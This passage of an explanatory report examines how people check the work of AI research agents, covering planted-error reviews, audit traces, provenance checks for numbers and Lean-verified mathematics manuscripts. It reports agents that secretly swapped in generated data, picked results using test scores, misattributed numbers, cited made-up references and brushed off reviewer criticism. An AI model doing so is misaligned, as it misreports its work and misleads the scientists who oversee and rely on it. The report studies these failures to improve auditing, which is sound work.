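The trial could have separated some of these explanations by having some teams search for errors unaided and consult ChatGPT only after writing down what they had found. Early reassurance from the tool could not then have shaped their search. Automation bias or divided attention would look like the better explanation if those teams had matched the human-only ones, while effort or expectations would be the more likely cause if they had still done worse. Until someone runs that test, looking for errors before opening the chat window is a sensible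 and easy precaution for a laboratory to take.

### The 37 per cent is out of date

The reproduction rate for AI-led teams is specific to the models of 2024 and to an awkward procedure, in which people carried files and error messages between ChatGPT and their own computers but were not allowed to use what they could see for themselves. Participants described invented lines of reasoning, long rounds of debugging, and material that ChatGPT could not take in at once. Brodeur and colleagues call the rate a lower bound on what a properly built autonomous system could do. The estimate is also imprecise because there were only 35 teams, and its 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 23 to 54 per cent.

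Research agents can now open the files, run the code and read the error messages by themselves. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents the harder task of rewriting the analysis, without the original code, for 48 social science papers that people had already confirmed to be reproducible. The three best agents' estimates had the same sign as the originals more than 85 per cent of the time and fell within the original 95 per cent confidence intervals more than 70 per cent of the time. Alizadeh and colleagues tested two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, on results that had come out identically in three manual runs, so that any failure could be attributed to the agent rather than the paper. Both agents reproduced a large share of the findings. Neither study repeated Brodeur's procedure, so their figures can't be compared directly with the 37 per cent, but a journal that wants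 to automate this step should start from the newer figures.

Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date, whereas a measured ability is less likely to go out of date because later models add to it. That is a good reason to stop using the 37 per cent figure to describe AI. The argument applies less well to the gap in major errors, which came from people and a tool working together. A better model would miss fewer errors, but its users might check it less. Nobody can predict the net effect from the model's scores alone, and measuring it would take a new trial with current tools.

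Reproducing a result also doesn't show that it is right. If a paper's code merges two datasets wrongly, an agent that runs it will reproduce the wrong number. To replace the human checker, a model would have to find mistakes in analyses that run without error messages and decide which ones matter.

### A hundred planted errors

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested the first of these abilities by planting ten errors in each of ten psychology papers and asking AI systems to review the papers. The errors covered statistics, causal reasoning, measurement and other matters. The models found the first batch of errors too easily, so Litvak made the test harder, partly by deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. In one paper, he removed the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

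GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, did best and caught 71 of the errors. Reviewer3, a commercial reviewing tool, caught the fewest, at 30. Running the same model several times found no more errors, but different systems missed different ones, and together they caught 93. A laboratory that uses AI to look for mistakes will therefore gain more from adding a second model than from rerunning the first. This need not cost much, since GPT-5.5 reviewed a paper for about 30 cents. Refine.ink, another commercial tool, cost around $50 per paper and caught 57 errors, but they included some that the general models had missed.

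All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, which leave no faulty sentence to notice. For example, Litvak had removed from one paper the details of preregistration (the plan that researchers file before collecting data) and the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. Without these, a reader can't tell whether the researchers tried many measures and reported only the one that worked.

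The test had no human reviewers, so it can't show whether 71 is better or worse than a person would do. It also didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, and caught about seven planted errors in each. Some of the remaining comments may identify real flaws in the original papers, and others may be wrong. If a scientist needs five minutes to assess each comment, checking one review takes more than four hours.

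Litvak regrets that the checking was limited. A language model decided whether each comment matched a planted error, and he verified only a sample of its decisions. He ran the tests between March and June 2026, so newer models may well do better. But the systems reviewed text without the data or code, which is a different task from the one Brodeur's teams did. Nobody knows whether the planted errors resemble those researchers make.

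### An AI reviewer that rejected the paper and changed little

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an agent has to act on criticism. They took research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other concerned how to detect when the data given to a model built for tables have changed in character. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results.

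The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 and the other 1 on the conference's six-point scale. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, and the reviewers thought their first ideas were reasonable. But the agents dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests and never started over. One agent concluded from a few failed attempts that no detector of the kind it was looking for could exist, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

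The agents also had an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. For instance, both the AI and the human reviewer of the paper on personas criticised the agent for hand-picking the traits it studied. However, the AI reviews listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. They added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have redesigned the experiments. They also cited a more lenient reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

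So the model could find a serious fault without anyone acting on how serious it was. Even this credits the AI reviewer with more than the study can show. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good. A laboratory could test for this by giving its AI reviewer a few strong papers as well as weak ones.

The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the same questions in their own way, so they may have been hard to please. Two papers is also a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The team repeated one of the projects with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and different software for running the agent. This agent found better data but again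 made no novel contribution. It spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, while the agents running on Opus 4.8 had left more than half of theirs unspent.

### Choosing between research proposals

Someone has to decide which research is worth doing before there are results to check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can make this decision in AI safety. A model is given two research proposals and predicts which one experienced researchers preferred. Random guessing would be correct half the time.

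Researchers often disagree about proposals, so the team had to find cases with a reasonably settled answer. Four researchers scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement between researchers in different pairs was only 53 per cent before the discussions, and rose to 68 per cent for revised judgements they felt strongly about. Baig and colleagues then kept only the pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the labels on these pairs 77 per cent of the time.

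Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60 per cent. The margin of error is about ten points either way, so even this score is only just distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although Baig and colleagues count both among the leading models on general agent tests. These results don't support the idea that this kind of judgement improves automatically as models get better at other things.

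The comparison may be unfair to both the people and the models. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong asked about web search and doubted that either had enough resources to give a considered opinion. A language model generated the proposals, and the labels record only which ones researchers preferred, because nobody carried out the projects to see which went better. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, Fable 5 reached 69 per cent. Baig and colleagues suspect that when two proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it.

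## What checkers need to see: experiments with traces and code

Errors of omission can go unnoticed in papers written by research agents, like the seven that every AI reviewer missed in Litvak's test. Such a paper describes only the experiment the agent reported, so a reader can't check what else the agent tried or which data it actually used. The agent's code and its trace, the record of what it did, can supply that evidence. Several experiments have measured how much the code and trace help checkers.

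### Four faults a paper can hide

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can take a machine-learning project from a task description to a written paper. They invented a task so that it could not have been in the training data of the systems' language models. A program has to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting rows of coloured shapes, such as "exactly three triangles, and a red symbol in fourth place".

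One fault Luo and colleagues looked for was a favourable choice of benchmarks, the standard datasets on which researchers compare methods. A spam filter can look excellent if its makers test it only on collections of email that every earlier filter handled well. The researchers offered each system 20 datasets, from easy to extremely hard, and asked it to pick four. They disguised the names and shuffled the order, but showed the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty and picked the first four datasets on the list in 82 per cent of the runs where it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 drew 47 per cent of its choices from the easiest of five groups when it could see the previous scores, and 18 per cent when it could not. The finished paper may describe only the four chosen datasets, without telling readers that the system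 had 16 others to choose from.

Data leakage happens when information from the test gets into the training. A program that learns to recognise pneumonia will score too well if its training data include other X-rays of the patients in the test. To detect leakage, the team reversed 20 or 30 per cent of the answers in the test data at random, so a method without leakage should not score much above 80 or 70 per cent. They ran each system 20 times and found no sign that either had looked at the test data. But The AI Scientist v2 reported 100 per cent in three runs and 97 per cent in another. In those runs it had used only part of the data or had generated its own. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs, and neither paper mentioned it. The reason recorded in its logs for generating data was faster training or prototyping.

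Misused metrics are performance measures that make a method look better than it is. For example, a weather model can have a small average error and still miss most heatwaves, and a paper that reports only the average would hide this. Luo and colleagues gave two AI systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two equally valid measures and arranged the data so that one would come out lower. Neither system consistently reported the more favourable measure, but their choices were arbitrary. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape-based measure in all 20 runs where the instructions listed it first, and usually reported both when the colour measure came first. The AI Scientist v2 replaced both with measures of its own in 16 of 40 runs.

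The most serious results concerned selection after the fact, or trying many things and reporting the one that happened to work. Suppose 20 methods guess at random on a yes-or-no test with 100 questions. Each should get about 50 right, but the best of them will typically get about 59, and if a paper reports only that one, the method will seem to work better than chance. Researchers guard against this by choosing among methods with a separate validation set and using the test set once, at the end.

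Both systems score their own experiments to decide which to develop or report, and Luo and colleagues checked whether the test results influenced that score. They took sets of five experiments ranked from best to worst on every measure, then reversed the order of the test results and left the training and validation results unchanged. A system that ignored the test results would have kept choosing the same experiment. Agent Laboratory chose the experiment with the best validation results in 78.5 per cent of 200 trials before the reversal and 43.5 per cent after it. For The AI Scientist v2, the figure fell from 82 to 31.5 per cent, and in 49 per cent of trials after the reversal it chose the experiment with the worst validation results, which it had never done before. Real results rarely conflict this sharply, so these trials show that the bias exists but not how much it inflates the results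 in an ordinary paper.

Shah presented the work in May 2026 at the World Conferences on Research Integrity. According to a news item reposted by Library Learning Space (2026), he said that both systems had made up data and p-hacked, which here means running an experiment several times and reporting only the best outcome. The results came from the earlier preprint, so "made up data" presumably refers to the undisclosed datasets that the systems generated. The news item also mentions how much sleuthing it took to find the problems, which suggests that scientists could publish such work without knowing about them.

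### Auditing with and without the record

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, could find the four faults when given written rules about what to look for. The model worked either from the paper alone or from the paper with the trace and the code. For each fault, the team assembled 200 examples, half with the fault and half without, so guessing would be right about half the time.

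| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with trace and code | Faults found, with trace and code | False alarms, with trace and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| All | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

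With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. The trace and code made it much more useful, especially for detecting data leakage, where the evidence may be a single line of code that splits the data wrongly. But it still flagged 30 per cent of the projects without the fault. If ten projects in every hundred had a given fault, an auditor with these rates would correctly flag about eight of them and wrongly flag 27 of the other 90, so someone would have to check about 35 flagged projects to find the eight with the fault.

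Luo and colleagues created some of the faults by hand because they were rare or absent in the systems' own work. For leakage, they rewrote the code to put the test data into the training set and changed the logs to match. The logs therefore contained evidence of the fault, which a real agent's logs might not. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method could miss faults that never reach the logs. They say the trace and the code each help, but give no separate figures for them.

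Auditors have improved so much since then that Gemini's 74 per cent is a poor guide to what they can do now. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how many errors language models find in papers that evaluate public policies. The early reasoning models found about 30 per cent. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July a model found 99 per cent in the part of the benchmark with one error at a time.

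Even a better auditor needs to see the evidence. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from a report by DiscoveryAgent, their research system, and falsified 25 of them, for instance by inflating a result or deleting a caveat. They then used GPT-5.6 Sol to look for the false ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors it found with the share of its accusations that were correct, was 0.965 out of 1 when it had the trace and 0.268 when it had only the report. The auditor could also answer "uncertain", which counted as failing to spot an error, so part of the lower score may reflect proper caution. Even so, an "uncertain" answer leaves the user's doubt unresolved.

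### A record that scientists can question

DiscoveryAgent's designers set three requirements for a system that keeps scientists in charge. Steerability lets an expert change the hypothesis between rounds. Transparency means the system records every action and saves each version of the code and data. Auditability means people can also question that record, trace a claim back to its analysis and reproduce the result. Millions of lines of logs might meet the transparency requirement, but nobody could audit them in an afternoon by reading them.

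To make its research auditable, the system has audit agents, which are language models that work outside the research and have access to the saved states and code. A read-only audit agent can search the files and answer questions, such as why the system ran a certain analysis, but it cannot change or rerun anything. Another kind can run code to reproduce a result or try a new analysis, and it saves its work in a separate folder so that nobody confuses it with the original research.

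How a system organises its record affects what auditors find. Queen and colleagues repeated the test of falsified claims with the records of two other systems, an ordinary coding agent and Kosmos, whose reports link each statement to its source. Auditors did worse with both than with DiscoveryAgent. One false claim in the Kosmos report said that 58.7 per cent of the stars had data in a certain colour band, when the true figure was 44.3 per cent. Only three of six auditors caught it, because the relevant summary only referred to another file containing the number. From the coding agent's report, the team removed a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the omission, because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. The team was testing its own system against rivals. The falsified claims also differed in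 difficulty, but DiscoveryAgent kept its lead after the team adjusted for that.

Queen and colleagues inserted 36 errors into a paper about an unfinished run of DiscoveryAgent, then randomly split eight reviewers into two groups of four. Everyone had an hour to work with the paper and the code. One group could also use the saved record and a read-only audit agent, while the other could search the code by keyword but could not use AI tools.

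| Average per reviewer | Paper and code | Paper, code, record and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The paper's summary describes this as 14 times more errors. The ratio is correct, but the four people in the code-only group found one planted error between them, so finding one more would have halved the ratio. The reviewers with the audit agent also missed about nine-tenths of the planted errors. Of the 33 problems they reported, 14 matched a planted error, and the others could be real flaws in the agent's work or mistakes by the reviewers.

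The study also cannot separate the value of the record from the value of AI help, because one group had both and the other had neither. A third group with an AI assistant but only the paper and code would have helped separate the two. The test of falsified claims gives partial evidence that the record itself helps, since the same auditor did much worse without the trace, but the question remains open for human reviewers.

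The audit agent also made mistakes. In one session it reported a statistical inconsistency, but the reviewer pointed to a figure in the paper that supported the original number. The agent then found that the two numbers measured different things and withdrew its objection. A less confident reviewer might have recorded the inconsistency as an error.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

A user with an agent's files can search them for each number in the agent's paper. This may catch some invented results, but it misses the most common kind of unsupported number.

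The evidence comes from *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-up papers to 15 recent studies in the physical and computational sciences. Of the 135 papers, 114 had integrity defects and none met all the criteria set by scientists, according to *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (EconoTimes, 2026). Results like these prompt talk of agents fabricating data. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examines the files to find out what went wrong.

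The team labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand and set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211 reported results, 53 lacked support. Six of these had no source in the files, but they were not necessarily invented, because an agent may calculate a number without saving it. The other 47 were in the files but belonged to something else. After adjusting for how it had chosen its sample, the team estimated that misattributed numbers made up about 81 per cent of the unsupported results.

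One paper reported a standard deviation as the error itself. Another credited its proposed method with a score of 0.9992 that the baseline had achieved. A third reported a 1.57-fold overhead for a quantum circuit, but the only match for that number was in a log, where it was the time in seconds that a step had taken.

#### Why searching for the number fails

A search finds misattributed numbers because they are in the files. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' samples, it accepted between 87 and 95 per cent of the unsupported numbers. Many numbers would also match by chance. Suppose an agent's files contain 2,000 results spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a paper reports an invented value to three decimal places. Each result has about a one in 1,000 chance of rounding to that value, so the chance of at least one match is

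1 − 0.999^2000 ≈ 0.86

Alfaqeeh and colleagues found much the same with real files. When they made reported numbers wrong by changing the last digits, 88 per cent still matched something.

Their alternative is a provenance check, which tests whether a number belongs to the result that the paper describes. For each match, it compares the words around the number in the paper with the words attached to the number in the files, such as the file name, column heading or label. The score is

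s = shared / (√all × √claim)

where "shared" is the number of words that the two contexts have in common, "claim" is the number of words in the paper's context, and "all" is the number of different words in the two contexts together. Suppose the paper's context has eight words, the file's has six, and four are the same. There are ten different words in all, so the score is 4 / (√10 × √8), or about 0.45. If they had only one word in common, the score would be about 0.10, below the checker's threshold of 0.12.

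The checker then tries ten decoys, which are slightly different values in the same context. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker certifies the original value only if that value scores higher than every decoy. This guards against false matches in files with many similar results under similar labels, where almost any number would have a plausible match.

In one paper, the checker certified an entropy of 0.8749 bits because the files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". In another, a result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries. A simple search would have accepted both results, but the checker did not certify the second because its best match was a configuration setting.

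#### "Not verified" does not mean false

The checker certified 85 of the 211 results, and human labels confirmed that 78 of those (92 per cent) came from the right source. In a typical sample, though, it would certify only about 23 per cent of the results. Among the results it left uncertified in papers that the team had kept aside for a final test, 19 of 31 had the right source, so a user who treated every uncertified result as false would reject more good results than bad ones. Often the checker had found the correct entry, but the sentence contained many other numbers, which reduced the overlap of words.

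Given the same evidence, a language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, accepted 95 per cent of the properly sourced results but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. On results that the team had not used for tuning, the two methods agreed in accepting 52, and 51 of those were right. A laboratory could therefore accept the source of a number when both methods accept it, and check the others itself.

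Two members of the research team assigned the labels without seeing the checker's verdicts, and they agreed closely with each other. The benchmark's overall failure rate is less certain because it depends on the AI judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a different model judge 30 of the papers in a somewhat different setup, and it passed 12 on integrity, whereas the official judge had passed six.

Checking only the main results may also give a false picture. The official judge rated the papers by Claude Opus 5.5 highly, but the checker certified only 14 per cent of their numbers, compared with 63 per cent of those in GPT-5.6 Sol's papers. The judge ran about 2.4 tests of numbers per paper, mostly on prominent results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5 may have got those results right while its other numbers were hard to trace, but they did not label enough of its numbers to confirm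 this.

### Linking claims to evidence as the agent writes

Alfaqeeh and colleagues had to reconstruct where numbers came from after the agents had finished. Google's Science One, an experimental research agent, records the source of each claim before it writes the paper. In *Science One Framework*, Meng and Pfister (2026) call this approach a chain of evidence. They require every claim to have a recorded link to evidence that supports it. The evidence could be a paper, a line in a log, a table of results or the code that ran.

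To meet the first requirement, Science One takes all its references from a database of papers, never from the language model's memory. It keeps the raw scores from its experiments in a record that it cannot edit, and tags each factual claim with the name of the file it is based on. A separate component then compares each claim with that file. If a claim goes further than its evidence, the component rewrites it more cautiously.

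The team also built an audit and applied it to 75 papers by Science One and rival systems, including The AI Scientist v2. The audit reran the code to check whether it reproduced the reported score, checked that the code solved the task without cheating, looked up every reference, and used language models to compare the described method with the code. Science One did best on all four checks. All its scores were reproduced and all its references existed, while as many as 21 per cent of a rival's references were made up. Some rival papers described sophisticated algorithms, but their code contained only a simple rule of thumb.

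Google designed both the system and the audit, so a good result was likely. The tasks in the audit also came with a program that scored each solution, which makes evidence easy to record. The biologist with the immune-cell data has no such program to test whether a gene drives the disease. The audit also checks less than the chain of evidence is supposed to cover. It checks that a reference exists, but not that it supports the sentence, which is harder to check. It reruns the reported score but not every other number in the paper. A user could check the other numbers with a provenance check like Alfaqeeh and colleagues'.

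With DiscoveryAgent, a scientist asks questions and an audit agent searches the record for answers. Science One instead tries to establish the source of every claim in advance, which saves the reader time but covers only the claims it wrote down. A user who wants to know why the agent abandoned a promising idea would need a record like DiscoveryAgent's. Developers could reasonably provide both a searchable record and sourced claims.

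### What a developer owes the user

These experiments suggest four kinds of record that users need and cannot create for themselves:

| Record | What it should contain | What it lets a user check |
|---|---|---|
| Complete trace | Every run in order, including failures, and the reasons for choosing among them | Whether the result is the best of many attempts, and whether the agent changed the data or the measure |
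| Runnable code | The exact version that produced the result, with the data, settings and random seeds | Whether the method matches the description, and whether the result comes out again |
| Links from claims to runs | The run, measure and file entry behind each number | Whether a real number describes the wrong experiment |
| Readable summary | The main decisions, departures from the instructions and known problems, with links to the details | Where to spend the time available |

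The software around the agent should write the trace, because an agent that writes its own account may leave things out. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the agents replaced the data and didn't mention it in their papers. The trace also has to include discarded runs. Otherwise, a checker may reproduce the winning experiment perfectly without learning that it was the best of twenty.

Running the code is the most direct way to test a result. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that its agents, which wrote and reviewed one another's papers for twelve weeks, were reliable checkers when they ran the code. The agents also kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to output files, so such links are feasible on a very large scale. Most of their experiments used fairly small language models, so rerunning everything was practical. A developer whose agent trains large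 models for weeks should at least save the intermediate results, so that a user can rerun the last steps without repeating the whole run.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that agents make links reliable by giving results descriptive labels and inserting numbers into the paper directly from the result files. They believe this would remove most of the misattribution they found.

Many developers supply less than this, and Ding and colleagues found no released traces for most of the systems they examined. Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require traces and code with any paper that an autonomous system produces, which would give developers a reason to provide them. The trace will not cover choices that people made outside the tool. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, proposes that researchers keep their own short record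 of those choices.

### Won't more records overload the user?

A scientist who already has too little time to check a report may not want a gigabyte of logs as well. DiscoveryAgent's designers likewise say that details get lost if people have to read millions of lines before every decision. A developer could also release everything in an unsorted folder and call the system transparent without helping users check its outputs.

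But much of the burden comes from searching, which good links reduce. The 99 papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran through their checker contained 14,577 numbers, or about 147 each. If a user needed three minutes to find the source of each number, checking one paper would take more than seven hours. If each number linked to the exact entry and took 30 seconds to confirm, it would take about 75 minutes. Both times per number are guesses, but they show how a larger record can mean less work if someone has organised it. The user could also check only the numbers that matter to the next experiment and leave the rest of the trace to an audit agent.

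Audit agents can also create overload. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) criticises a project that used Claude Opus 5.5 to look for errors in published papers and announced 872 major ones. Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to examine a few of the alleged errors in papers Torrey knew. The first alleged error was that a paper on galaxies had matched its simulations to observations by mixing different calibrations. Torrey thought the paper's claim of agreement was perhaps generous but backed by evidence, and he found the proposed correction almost unreadable. Durrett concludes that the project, which was supposed to have AI spend time on people's errors, had people spending their time on AI's errors.

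Torrey looked at too few cases to show how many of the 872 are wrong. Checking them all would take experts 436 hours at half an hour each. The people who run an audit should do more of this work by checking a sample before they publish the list and attaching to each accusation the passage, line of code or rerun that supports it. An audit tool built into a research agent should do the same for its user, so that a biologist who saves a day of reading code doesn't spend it checking false alarms.

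### Good records of poor experiments

Even a perfect record can only show where a result came from. Alfaqeeh and colleagues stress that their checker certifies a number's source, and that the experiment that produced it may still be flawed.

DiscoveryAgent's study of genes in immune cells contained such a flaw. The system identified paralogs, genes that arose from copies of the same ancestral gene, by comparing the first letters of their names. It therefore treated all genes whose names began with "CD" as relatives, although many are unrelated. An audit agent later uncovered the rule, but the record did not mark it as an error. Someone had to know enough biology to see that the rule made no sense and that it undermined the conclusion of that round.

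Missing experiments are harder to notice because they leave nothing in the trace. The same study reported that "relay genes", which both influence and are influenced by many other genes, were unusually promising drug targets. But well-studied genes are more likely to appear in a database of possible targets, and DiscoveryAgent had not adjusted for this. When the researchers used audit agents to repeat the analysis and adjust for how much was known about each gene, the pattern weakened, and only the link with small-molecule drugs remained.

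## OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts: when a program can check the result

A biologist checking a research agent's report has to worry about experiments the agent never ran. This is less of a problem in mathematics, because a complete proof contains everything a reader needs to check it. If someone writes the proof in a suitable formal language, a program called a proof checker can test every step. A developer can run the proof checker before publishing, and so do much of the verification that users have to do in other sciences. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, with some of the proofs checked in this way.

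### The release and the sign error

On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that they concern 372 problems in geometry, computer science, algebra and other subjects. OpenAI counts 63 per cent of these problems as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). One result listed in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) is that at least six colours are needed to colour a flat plane so that any two points exactly one unit apart have different colours.

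People had little part in producing the proofs. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average computing effort as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Emami and colleagues criticise leaving scientists to review only the finished product, but they make an exception for work that a program can verify, of which mathematics is the clearest example.

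On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse). The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI attached an explanation to each and revised 14 more, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). Some revisions repaired proofs, and others corrected a theorem's statement or clarified its assumptions.

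None of the three withdrawn papers came with code for Lean, the proof checker that OpenAI used. About 45 per cent of all the manuscripts did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog. The release notes had warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The low rate of withdrawals, three out of 722, is little guide to how many errors remain, because few people can have read many of the papers closely within a day.

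### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language as well as a proof checker. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes it as the most popular language of its kind among mathematicians and uses it mainly because of Mathlib, a library of mathematics that people have already verified in it. Here is a very small theorem in Lean:

```lean
theorem even_sum (a b : Nat) : ∃ c, 2 * a + 2 * b = 2 * c :=
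  ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first line states that for any whole numbers a and b, there is a whole number c such that 2a + 2b = 2c. In other words, the sum of two even numbers is even. The second line proves this by setting c to a + b and calling `omega`, a routine for simple arithmetic, to show that the equation holds. A small core program, the kernel, checks the result. If the proof used a + b + 1 instead, the equation would be false and Lean would reject the proof.

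A sign error in a long proof would stop Lean in the same way, at the first step that no longer followed. A human referee might miss the error because the calculation looks routine. Lean also lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing step and carry on, but it then marks that theorem, and every later theorem that depends on it, as unfinished. If OpenAI had formalised all three withdrawn papers, the faulty argument would have shown up before the other two papers were built on it.

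A proof that passes the check is also correct no matter how many other attempts failed, whereas the best of many machine-learning experiments may owe its score to luck. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372. Leech and colleagues complain that OpenAI supplied the prompts, and summaries of the model's reasoning, for only ten results. The missing material matters to anyone who wants to know how the model works, but readers don't need it to trust a theorem that Lean has checked. It would be more useful for manuscripts that Lean hasn't checked, since a model that makes thousands of attempts will sometimes produce a convincing but wrong argument.

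### Does the formal statement match the paper?

Lean checks the proof of whatever statement the author typed, which may not be the theorem in the paper. Lean's own manual makes the check conditional on the reader believing that the formal statement has its intended meaning. Buzzard gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no two positive whole numbers raised to the same power above 2 can add up to a third number raised to that power. A careless version might look like this:

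```lean
theorem fermat (x y z k : Nat) (h : k > 2) : x^k + y^k ≠ z^k := by
  sorry
```

The statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will still accept it as well-formed. Nobody could replace the `sorry` with a real proof, so someone would eventually notice the mistake.

A statement that is too easy to prove causes more trouble. Suppose the author accidentally added a second condition, k < 2. No number is both above and below 2, so the theorem would cover no cases, and Lean would accept a one-word proof of it. The file would pass every mechanical test but prove nothing about Fermat's Last Theorem.

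Some of OpenAI's Lean files prove less than the papers they accompany. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code and estimates that in about 38 of these, roughly one in eight, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean file proves only the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard considers that result impressive, but Lean has not checked the proof of the full conjecture. OpenAI never presented these files as covering the main theorems, but a reader who sees a Lean badge next to a title could easily assume that they do. It would take OpenAI little effort to add a label stating the exact theorem that Lean checked.

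An expert can usually compare the two statements easily, but not when Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement depends on definitions that take up about 5,600 lines of code, in a library that AI wrote. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all. He regards the existence of the proof as the best evidence that they are right. This makes sense, because a garbled definition of one of the groups would probably make the classification false, and so impossible to prove. The proof is weaker evidence that the statement isn't accidentally too easy.

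Software can reduce how much a person has to read. Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, lists a tool called Comparator that takes two files. One contains a statement that a person has read and trusts, with the proof left blank, and the other contains the AI's proof. Comparator tests whether the proof establishes exactly that statement, using only an approved list of axioms, the assumptions that need no proof. It can also check the proof with a second kernel. This is a useful precaution because Lean had a soundness bug in 2026, a fault that can let a false proof through. OpenAI's repository includes files for Comparator, so a mathematician can read a short statement and use the tool to check the proof.

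Running the check can take more computing power than a user has. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He put the code in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, in case it was harmful, and soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could not make any claims about the proof until he had seen the code compile. The company then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and he compiled the code on that.

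On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems. A month later, Buzzard wrote that for many of the papers people had still not run all the tests he recommends, though he had no reason to expect any to fail. OpenAI had done the laborious part of the verification for these papers, but mathematicians still have to do the much smaller part that remains.

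### The papers without a certificate

More than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so people have to read them to check them. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises a report by The Verge, argues that this work falls on everyone except OpenAI. More than three dozen mathematicians told The Verge what they thought of the release, using words such as "overwhelming" and "surreal".

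The writing makes the manuscripts harder to check. theHigherGeometer (2026), in a post on a social network for mathematicians, quotes a writer who found that most of the papers, and perhaps all, were hard to read even for experts. Someone had asked Anthropic's Claude for a better version of one of them, on the Unique Games Conjecture, and got it. The writer wondered why OpenAI hadn't done the same. The question is fair, because one rewrite by the developer would save every reader from struggling through a badly written paper. OpenAI promises better exposition and citations in future releases, and says it will add more Lean proofs to this one.

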